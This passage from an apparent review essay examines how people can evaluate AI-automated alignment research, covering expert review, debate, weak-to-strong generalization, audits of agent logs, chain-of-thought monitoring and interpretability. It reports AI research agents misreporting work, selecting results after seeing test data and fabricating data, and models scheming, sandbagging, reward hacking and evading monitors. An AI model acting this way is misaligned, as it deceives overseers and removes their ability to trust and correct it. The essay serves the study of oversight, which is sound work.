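This is good evidence that experts can recognise weak AI research, at least when they know the question well. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts and made specific objections. However, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. More importantly for the argument about human review, both papers were plainly poor, so the study doesn't show whether the same experts would notice a serious error in an AI-written paper that looked excellent. Each review also takes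 days of work by someone who has already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study on more papers and with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Other groups have hidden the authorship from reviewers, which comes closer to judging the output alone. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the developers of The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, submitted three papers it had written to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. In 2025 a paper by another system, Zochi, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and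 answer the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues think we can learn little from acceptances like these about how reliably a system does good research. AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist team disclosed all three of its submissions, but one acceptance in three at a single workshop is still weak evidence.

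Blind review may also fail to test whether a paper's results are true, which is what matters for safety. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) describes a careful study in which ten experts rated five AI-written and 15 human-written papers, with the fonts and layout of the human papers removed so that they wouldn't reveal the source. The experts scored novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility, which here meant whether the paper gave enough detail about its methods. A paper could score well on all five and still report a false result.

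*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports a direct check for false statements in papers written by Jr. AI Scientist, another automated system. The check compared the text with the actual code and experimental results, setting aside whether the papers were good enough to publish. It found no references to nonexistent papers and no invalid methods such as letting test data leak into training, but did find other problems. This kind of check is closer to what a safety decision needs, but it takes much more than a few hours with the finished paper, which is all a conference reviewer normally gives it.

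### How AI can help people to review

If human review isn't enough, AI can help review the research. Methods that use AI to extend people's ability to judge AI output are called *scalable oversight*. Carlsmith lists several, and an evaluator can combine them.

In *imitation*, developers train an AI to predict what expert reviewers would say about a piece of research, then use it to review far more papers than the experts could read. The AI inherits the experts' biases, so imitation mainly adds speed and volume.

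In *debate*, two AIs argue about a question, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and a human decides which has the better case. The hope is that the human won't have to search the whole paper for mistakes, because one debater has an incentive to find the weakest step and the human only has to judge the dispute about it. This helps because a specific flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

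Experts can also write down the principles they use, such as "test a detector on models that played no part in building it", and have AI reviewers follow them. Carlsmith calls such a document a *constitution*, and AIs might help improve it over time.

Some of these reviews, such as one in which a large team of AIs spends a week on a single paper, would take too much computation for everyday use. Developers reduce the computation through *distillation*, which means training a new AI to reproduce the original process's verdicts. They then use that AI as one part of a better review process, and they can repeat these steps many times.

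*Decomposition* means dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Suppose that a lab wants to know whether its new model is scheming. Its researchers have already built a *model organism*, a model that they deliberately trained to hide an aim so that they could study it. They also have a detector that looks for signs of concealment in a model's internal activity. An AI-written report now claims that the new model isn't scheming, because the detector didn't flag it. A reviewer could divide this claim into four questions:

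- Does the detector's code do what the report describes?
- How often does the detector catch the model organism?
- Is it true that the detector didn't flag the new model?
- If the new model were scheming, would the detector catch it as reliably as it catches the model organism?

The reviewer can check the reported results by running the code. But even if everything is as the report describes and the detector catches the model organism 98% of the time, she still doesn't know whether it would work on a model that had started scheming without being deliberately trained to. Bowkis and colleagues use a very similar question, about how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the next system, as an example of the judgement still needed after decomposition.

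She could try to divide this question too. Researchers could build several more model organisms by different methods and see whether the detector catches them all. That would be useful, and anyone could check the results. But somebody would still have to judge whether any of these models is similar enough to a real schemer, perhaps without a confirmed example to compare them with.

This remaining judgement can matter more than all the checks. Suppose that the reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the new model is scheming. Let *q* be her probability that the detector works on real schemers as well as it does on the model organism. If it doesn't, assume that it never catches them, and assume that it never flags an honest model. Once she learns that the detector didn't flag the new model, her probability that the model is scheming should be

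0.1 × (1 − 0.98*q*) / [0.1 × (1 − 0.98*q*) + 0.9].

If *q* is 0.9, the result is about 1.3%. If *q* is 0.3, it is about 7.3%, which is not much lower than her initial estimate. Two reviewers who agree about every line of code and every test result could therefore reach very different conclusions about the model.

Decomposition still helps in this example, because it shows the reviewers exactly where they disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think it is useful whenever each smaller question is easier to judge than the original one, but whether this is true of the hardest questions in alignment research remains open. They point out that current methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each smaller question, which isn't realistic where experts disagree. They also expect the answers to be hard to combine when their uncertainties are related. Better training for judges, or software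 that makes an agent point out its important decisions, might improve the individual answers, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt this would be enough.

### How well assisted review works

Some early evidence was encouraging. Leike reported in 2022 that people found 50% more flaws in a piece of work when an AI model wrote critiques to help them. He was surprised that the critiques helped so much, because the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't superhuman. He suggested that the reviewers may not have been very careful. The result therefore shows that AI can help people notice flaws they could have found alone, but it is less informative about flaws they couldn't have found.

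The same research tested whether models could detect flaws that they didn't report, by comparing how well a model told good answers from bad ones with how well its written critiques exposed the bad ones. The gap was small, which Leike found reassuring, but it didn't shrink as models got larger, which he found worrying.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could consult several AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But the reviews mixed the most serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewer was also more generous than the experts, usually returning a "weak reject". One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in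 their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

Different AI reviewers can also give different verdicts. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had several models score 75 papers written by five AI systems. Claude and Gemini scored one system's papers more than twice as high as the next best system's. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with the other models' scores (about 0.32), and it may have used different criteria. A lab's choice of AI reviewer could therefore affect which research the lab trusts.

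For now, AI review may be most useful for deciding what people should read. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark for automated research systems, used an automated review as a first filter. No system averaged more than 2 out of 4. Ten papers passed, and each went to three human experts. This saves a lot of expert time and gives people a chance to catch bad papers that the AI let through, but they won't see any good papers that it rejected.

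To find out how much AI help improves human judgement, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the reviewers don't. Leike suggests planting flaws in a piece of work and measuring how many of them reviewers find with and without AI help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't. The non-experts judge the work with AI help, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the experts'.

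Carlsmith describes an extreme version of this test, in which a huge team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, has to evaluate new string theory research. They can divide the work into as many parts as they like and listen to AIs debate every point. He thinks they would still be in a poor position to judge it. They could probably check some of the algebra, but they wouldn't know whether the theory addressed an important problem or which of two expert-sounding replies had missed the point. If an AI produced superhuman string theory, human string theorists might be no better placed to judge it than the crowd workers.

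Carlsmith doesn't give up on scalable oversight because of this, since evaluating research at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier. The reviewers would be more like string theorists reading another string theorist's paper. It is unclear how long this will last. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike describes current alignment work as still "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Success with assisted review now wouldn't show that the same methods will work once the AI doing the research understands the subject much better than any of its reviewers.

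## Judging the researcher by tasks that can be checked

A company that needs documents translated from a language none of its staff can read can't judge the translations directly, but it can give the translator a text for which it already has a good translation and compare the two versions. If she does well, the company has some reason to trust her with the rest. It has much less reason if the sample was very different from the job, such as a bus timetable when the job is a contract.

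Evaluators can judge an AI researcher in the same way, using its work on tasks they can check to predict how well it will do on tasks they can't. It is hard to know how far such a prediction can be trusted.

### Climbing from level 1 to level 3

Carlsmith explains the method with physics problems at three levels of difficulty. Suppose evaluators can grade answers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train an AI only on level 1 problems, then test it on level 2. If it does well, it can handle problems harder than any it trained on, which is some evidence that it will do well on level 3 too.

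The evaluators could probably have improved the AI by training it on level 2 as well, but then they would have had no harder problems left to test how it behaves beyond its training. Level 2 can stand in for problems nobody can grade only if the evaluators act during the experiment as though they can't grade it either.

The inference needs three premises:

- The grades at levels 1 and 2 are correct. If the graders reward confident prose at both levels, an AI that learned to write it at level 1 will pass level 2 as well.
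- The step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2 in whatever affects the AI's performance.
- The AI isn't managing the evidence. In other words, it doesn't do honest work where it expects people to check and something else where it doesn't.

The premise about resemblance is the hardest to establish. Suppose that problems at the three levels take two, four and eight steps of algebra, and that the AI gets each step right 95% of the time. It will solve about 90% of the problems at level 1 and 81% at level 2, and the evaluators could correctly predict 66% at level 3 from these figures. But if level 3 instead consists of problems on which physicists don't agree what a good answer would look like, the first two scores are a poor guide to the third.

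Alignment research may be more like the second case. The three levels might be repeating a published experiment, designing a new one, and judging whether we can learn anything about a far more capable system from experiments on today's models. Each task is harder than the one before, but the last is also a different kind of task, because no experiment can settle the question when the judgment is made.

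Carlsmith says outright that the method doesn't work on schemers. For example, suppose that before any test, evaluators give a 60% probability to the AI being honest and good enough for level 3, 30% to its being honest but not good enough, and 10% to its scheming. The able AI and the schemer would each pass the level 2 test 95% of the time, and the less able AI 30% of the time. After a pass, the three probabilities are about 75%, 12% and 13%. The pass has greatly reduced the worry about ability but not the worry about scheming, so evaluators need separate evidence against scheming, for example from the model's internal workings.

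### Weak teachers and strong students

A related experiment varies the supervisor rather than the problems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They hoped that the large model could already do the task from its pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text), so that the small model only had to indicate which task was wanted. The risk was that the large model would learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes.

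The experiment has three steps. Researchers first fine-tune the small model on correct answers, which makes it the teacher, and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tune the large model on those labels to produce the student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. This last score is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

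PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student can have a high PGR without being good. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 64% and a student at 63%, the PGR is also 0.75, but the student gets 37% of the answers wrong.

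On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. On *reward modelling*, where a model predicts which chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the tasks tested, reward modelling is the closest to judging open-ended work, so this result is the most discouraging for applying the method to research.

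Burns and colleagues also found that on chess puzzles, a very strong student learned almost nothing from a very weak teacher. They then had the teacher train a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. This clearly helped with chess, but in early trials it helped only a little with the language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it kept fitting the faulty labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but nobody can find that moment without the correct answers. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

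Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which these 2023 experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, a future model will probably understand in detail how people think, so it could easily learn to predict what a human supervisor would say instead of what is true. GPT-4 was much less likely to have learned how a small model goes wrong. Second, GPT-4's pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, whereas superhuman ability may be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates it. Even so, PGR is still used, and in 2026 Anthropic gave research agents the task of raising it.

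### How far one step reaches

In simple cases, models apply what they learn on easy problems to harder ones. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a small model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled by three rotations could also solve cubes scrambled by four or five.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at larger steps. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated the difficulty of each question with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

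1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. They then divided each set into ten groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned models on one group, and tested them on the others.

Training helped most on the neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Across large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On one broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on slightly harder questions, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

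Human ideas of difficulty were also a poor guide to what is difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with its difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems, but −0.08 in another. This is a problem for using Carlsmith's ladder, because evaluators would probably order research tasks by their own sense of what is hard. A step from level 2 to level 3 that looks small to them could be very large for the AI.

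Kordi and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained them only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The training method seems to matter a lot. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances improved performance on hard ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to spot poor coding practices and found that fine-tuning on easily detected ones made one model worse at detecting the hard ones, apparently because it had memorised its training examples.

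Even fine-tuning may generalize better than it first appears to. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes models whose performance outside their training subject fell at first and then recovered with more training, so a researcher who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that nothing had carried over. The study's strong models also improved at mathematics, code and science after learning from long worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game. Weaker models seemed to copy the length of the solutions but not the reasoning that made them useful.

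The best recent evidence for the ladder comes from realistic programming work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 700 tasks that hidden tests could grade. It reports gains of 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the training data was collected. On one benchmark, made up of software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in the training, the model went from solving 1 task in 20 to solving 5. This is a step up in difficulty, although the result comes from a single training run and the model still failed 15 of the 20 long tasks.

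### When the task changes in kind

All the tasks in these experiments have checkable answers. The evidence is less encouraging when the task itself changes. In the study of procedures across representations, models that had learned a procedure in one form barely improved, or got worse, on the same procedure in a different form.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics and code with training on open-ended conversation. Training with an automatic answer checker could improve open-ended performance only up to a point, whatever prompts the researchers used. Further progress needed a reward model. Training on conversation with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic checker.

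This asymmetry is a problem for a plan to train an AI researcher on checkable tasks and then trust it on tasks that can't be checked. But the study covers only short answers without extended reasoning, so its results may not apply to an agent that works on a project for days. The gains on open-ended tasks also show only that a judge preferred the answers, and an AI can win that preference through sycophancy.

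Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' ability to write well doesn't show that training on enough checkable tasks eventually brings skill at fuzzy ones. Writing is a fuzzy task, they say, but people can give reliable feedback on it, so models could have learned it directly from that feedback. It therefore isn't an example of skill generalizing to tasks where human feedback fails.

A model can also pick up on the wrong feature of a task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of a model without correct labels for the task at hand. One method trains a truth detector on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder material such as solutions to mathematics problems. When prompts mentioned that a character agreed with a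 randomly chosen solution, most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning rather than by truth.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A lab that used such a method on alignment questions might get confident verdicts that depend, for example, on whether a conclusion sounds like something the lab believes, and it would have no answer key to check them against. The experiments used fairly small models and left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, so other techniques may hold up better.

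Even correct answers at level 1 can mislead. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama models quickly earned high rewards in mathematics training, but a substantial share of their correct answers were memorised and not supported by their written reasoning. Models whose pretraining suited the subject generalised much better. Someone looking only at the training scores could easily have missed the difference.

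### Imitating Bob, and testing behaviour at scale

Developers could train an AI to imitate a researcher they already trust, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, instead of hoping that the AI's skill will extend to harder tasks. If the AI reliably produces the work Bob would have produced, including on questions whose answers nobody can judge, people have as much reason to trust the AI as they have to trust Bob.

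Nobody yet knows whether this can work. The developers can train on Bob's papers, notes and messages but not on his thoughts, and one person may not have written enough. The AI may also learn Bob's style without his judgement, much as the weaker models learned to write long solutions without reasoning well. Carlsmith thinks experiments can help settle this. For example, developers could leave Bob's last ten projects out of the training data, give the AI the same starting points, and ask Bob whether he would stand behind the results. Even if he would, those ten projects would still differ from the questions that nobody can judge, so imitation too must assume that the two are similar enough.

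Developers also need to know about an AI's conduct, such as whether it follows rules and admits to failed experiments. Carlsmith suggests very large sets of automated tests that show how a model behaves in many circumstances. Researchers can put the same model through a thousand variations of one situation, which psychologists can't do with a person. Other AIs could search the results for patterns, propose principles that explain them, and check whether those principles predict the model's behaviour in new tests.

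*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) is a small test of whether good conduct carries over to new tasks. The researchers trained agents to follow rules whose violation a program can detect, then tested them on office tasks that had their own rules and were kept out of training. The agents had picked up a general habit of not acting on a target that the user hadn't named, such as an unfamiliar email address. But they still broke the rules at a rate of 16.7%, and the researchers claim only "measurable transfer, not general policy semantics". The office tasks also shared two tools with the training tasks, so the agents had to generalize only a fairly short way.

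### Results that the AI hasn't seen

Researchers can create harder tests from questions that people have already answered but whose answers the AI has never seen. They can remove recent results from the training data or use results that appeared after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. Carlsmith proposes this mainly as a way to test AI-assisted review. For instance, physicists who don't know string theory could try to use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that it hasn't seen. But the same results can also be used to test the AI researcher itself. Kirgis and colleagues did this by giving agents the central questions of unpublished papers.

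Held-back results let evaluators test an AI without judging its argument, because they can compare its conclusion with what later turned out to be true. Developers could test forecasting the same way, by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. Carlsmith also suggests building a simple simulated civilisation, asking an AI to predict its future, and then running the simulation to check the prediction.

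The test fails if the answer has leaked into the training data, because the AI may then remember what it was supposed to work out. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their own questions. The test also draws only on finished research, so it includes only questions that people managed to answer. An AI that does well on them has shown that it can solve problems within reach of existing methods, but some of the most important problems in alignment may not be of that kind.

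### Testing the training process instead of the model

*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing the program that trains a model instead of the finished model. Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, points out that a finished model may be too capable for people to evaluate, but that people wrote the program that trains it. He suggests running this program many times, each time in a different simulated world with its own training data, and seeing what the resulting models do.

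Each simulated world needs its own definition of failure, which its designers write as code. Failure might mean that the AI takes control of the simulated society, or that somebody uses the AI to destroy everyone. The designers can let events run to the end, which they couldn't do in reality. Kalai compares the simulations to the written principles that some developers give their models. A principle such as "Don't kill everyone" is hard to test, but a simulation can show whether everyone in it died.

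If the worlds are independent draws from some distribution, the test supports a statistical guarantee. If a training process would produce a dangerous model in a share ε of the worlds, the chance that *n* trials reveal no failure is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. A process that fails 5% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 trials, so 100 clean trials would be strong evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 300 clean trials. Each trial requires training a model from scratch on data made for that world, and Kalai accepts that the idea is expensive.

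The guarantee covers further worlds from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been one of the draws. Kalai proposes using a wide range of simulations, because a single one offers no guarantee if its designers get something wrong, and a wide range is more likely to include the conditions that matter. Variety doesn't help if every simulation has the same defect. For example, all of them might be too simple, or a very capable model might be able to tell any simulation from reality. The argument therefore still depends on a premise about resemblance, but between worlds instead of tasks.

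### Can anyone measure generalization to a task they can't judge?

Bowkis and colleagues make a general objection to these methods. They distinguish the *true task*, which people want the AI to do, from the *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An AI that gets good at the proxy may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But somebody still has to judge the experiments it designs to find out whether this makes it good at the true task, and the proxy was only needed because people can't judge those experiments reliably.

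They add that a proxy is no better than the evaluation it is based on. Suppose the existing honesty tests detect outright lies but miss misleading omissions. An AI could learn to predict their results almost perfectly without learning to detect misleading omissions. It might even learn to classify a model that misleads people by omission as honest, because the tests do.

A good enough theory of generalization would answer the objection, because developers could then predict performance on the true task without measuring it, much as engineers calculate how a new bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. For neural networks, such theory is at an early stage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student will outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that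 the teacher must itself generalize well and be well calibrated, with confidence that matches its accuracy. Human supervisors are unlikely to meet those conditions on hard-to-supervise tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to gather evidence in the meantime. One is to reuse the comparison between novices and experts that they propose for testing AI-assisted review. People who know no cryptography could supervise an AI's training in it, and cryptographers who took no part in the training could then grade the AI's work to measure how far it had surpassed its supervisors. Burns and colleagues' experiments have the same structure, since the researchers had correct answers that the weak teacher didn't.

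The other option is to use research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could train several versions of an agent on different proxies and see which does best on problems that scientists have solved since the cutoff. An older model would have an earlier cutoff, so there would be more of these problems to test it on, but it would also be less capable.

These replies show that work on checkable tasks is evidence. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that nobody can measure generalization *directly* in these cases, and indirect evidence is common in science. If indirect evidence were worthless, the company in the opening example would learn nothing by testing its translator.

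But these tests only include tasks that somebody could eventually judge. Cryptographers can show how an AI performs when its supervisors lack expertise, but some questions about much more capable systems are hard because nobody has the expertise or can safely run the experiment. An AI that does well on tasks that novices can't judge may not do as well on tasks that nobody can judge, and no collection of solved problems can show that it does.

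The point about proxies also still partly holds. Testing an AI against completed research avoids the problem when an experiment produced the answer, because the answer then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. The problem remains if "completed" means only that reviewers found the paper convincing, since an AI that matches the paper may be matching the reviewers' mistakes.

The objection is therefore much weaker for empirical alignment research than for conceptual research, because in empirical research later experiments can expose a bad prediction about the AI. For conceptual fields, Carlsmith suggests testing AIs on narrow questions where experts agree, such as whether an objection to a philosophical argument is forceful. An AI that passed would have shown that it can recognise and produce arguments that philosophers respect, but it could still be wrong about the large questions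 on which those philosophers disagree.

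## Judging how the work was done

An AI with a good record on checkable tasks can still do a particular piece of research badly, and the finished report may not show it. If an agent tries 20 training methods that don't work and writes a paper only about the one that looked effective by luck, the paper may look exactly like an honest report of a method that worked the first time. An evaluator has to know about the other 19 attempts to tell the two apart.

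### What a finished paper leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this fault, which they call post-hoc selection bias, in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. They also looked for three other faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, and picking whichever measure of success makes the result look best.

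Luo and colleagues invented a new task so that it couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data. A program has to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, for example accepting a string only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. Because they controlled all the data, they could design a separate test for each fault.

Luo and colleagues tested for selection after the fact by studying the step in which each system scores its own experiments and decides which to take further. Researchers are supposed to choose a method by its results on training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five candidate experiments, then reversed the test results so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test result. This should not have affected the choice, but The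 AI Scientist v2 chose the best candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the worst 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. This could happen without either system intending to deceive, because the scoring step could see the test results.

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without access to those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had cut down the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

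The other choices were often arbitrary. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four listed in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 favoured the easiest datasets when it could see the best previous scores. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately misused metrics, but the systems' choice of metric depended partly on which one the instructions mentioned first. Someone who read only a system's paper would see four datasets and a reasonable metric, but not how the system chose them.

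### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They first gave the auditor, a Gemini model from 2025, only the paper and the task description, and then added the logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms from the paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
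|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about what a coin toss would give, to 74.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

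The improvement is large, but the audit is still a weak basis for trust. If 10% of an AI's projects have a particular fault, a project that passes an audit of the paper alone still has about a 9.6% chance of having it. When the auditor also sees the logs and code, that chance falls to about 3.3%. But only about 22% of the projects this auditor flags have the fault, so people would have to investigate many sound projects to find the bad ones.

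The real advantage of logs may also be smaller. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and, in the case of leaked data, altered the logs to match. The logs therefore contained evidence of these faults. They acknowledge that their method may miss more subtle or adversarial misuse and faults that never appear in the logs.

Later work has tried to make such audits more thorough. *Beyond Execution* (2026) is about experiments in which the code finishes and produces plausible numbers but silently departs from the plan, a particular risk when an agent runs short of computing power or can't load a saved model. Its auditing system compares the numbers, the reasoning and the structure of the code with a reference. The system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) takes each claim in an agent's paper, looks for the code that should support it, and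 runs that code. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a research system for scientists, used audit agents to prevent leakage of test data and detect forbidden downloads.

These methods need a usable record, and research systems differ in what they keep. When the DiscoveryAgent team collected material for an audit experiment, one system supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and results, while a simpler coding agent had left a single unstructured folder of logs, code and figures.

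An auditor also has to read the record rather than the agent's summary of it. *Agon* (2026) describes a research agent that declared a hypothesis confirmed when its results were statistically indistinguishable from noise. The agent had treated a summary that sounded like progress as evidence, without checking the raw logs. A reviewer who relied on the same summary would probably have made the same mistake.

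A correct result can come from bad reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) maps the steps in an agent's written reasoning and looks for hypotheses it never tested, evidence it ignored and contradictions it left unresolved. *Position* (2026), a paper about agents that get the right answer by the wrong mechanism, explains that an agent that is wrong about why something works can't predict where it will stop working. That is a serious problem in alignment, where people usually want to apply a result to a more capable model than the one in the experiment.

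### What a chain of thought can show

Logs of code and results record what an agent did, but often not why. An agent might drop half of a dataset because the full set was too slow to process, or because the remaining half gave a better score. Its chain of thought may contain the reason.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reading a model's chain of thought might work. First, models sometimes need to write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. A calculation with too many successive steps can't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For hard enough tasks, some of the actual reasoning must therefore appear in the text, and current models mostly write it in language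 people can understand.

Second, models often reason in writing even when they don't need to, a habit that further training could change. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on this habit and how much on models needing to write out their reasoning.

Sabotaging a long research project without anyone noticing would probably take a lot of reasoning, but leaving one failed run out of a report takes hardly any. A chain of thought that doesn't mention leaving anything out is therefore poor evidence that the report is complete.

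Models that exploit flaws in a test or manipulate data often write openly in their reasoning that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Developers who read the reasoning have also found bugs in their own tests and cases where the model had detected that it was being tested. But Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to reason in writing, monitoring its reasoning can catch some misbehaviour but doesn't provide strong evidence that the model is safe.

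Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of 2025 scored well on difficult benchmarks. These scores describe a model's behaviour under ordinary conditions, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

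Such tests have since given more worrying results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Deliberate underperformance is especially relevant to automated research because a scheming AI could use it to withhold good work.

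These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged more serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol.

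The last result is hard to interpret alongside the others, because fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor detects less. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, the count alone can't show how much each contributed to the fall. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so better behaviour is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the fall. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

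### Looking inside the model

A chain of thought is still text that the model writes. *Interpretability* researchers try to read the model's computation directly. Carlsmith calls this transparency and counts it among the process-focused methods.

If this worked perfectly, it could solve much of the problem of judging conceptual research. If developers could establish from a model's internal activity that it was sincerely trying to find the truth and wasn't withholding doubts about its conclusion, they would have reason to take its argument seriously even if nobody could judge the argument directly. They could largely stop worrying about sycophancy and sabotage, but they would still need evidence that the model was good at this kind of question, because an honest researcher can be wrong.

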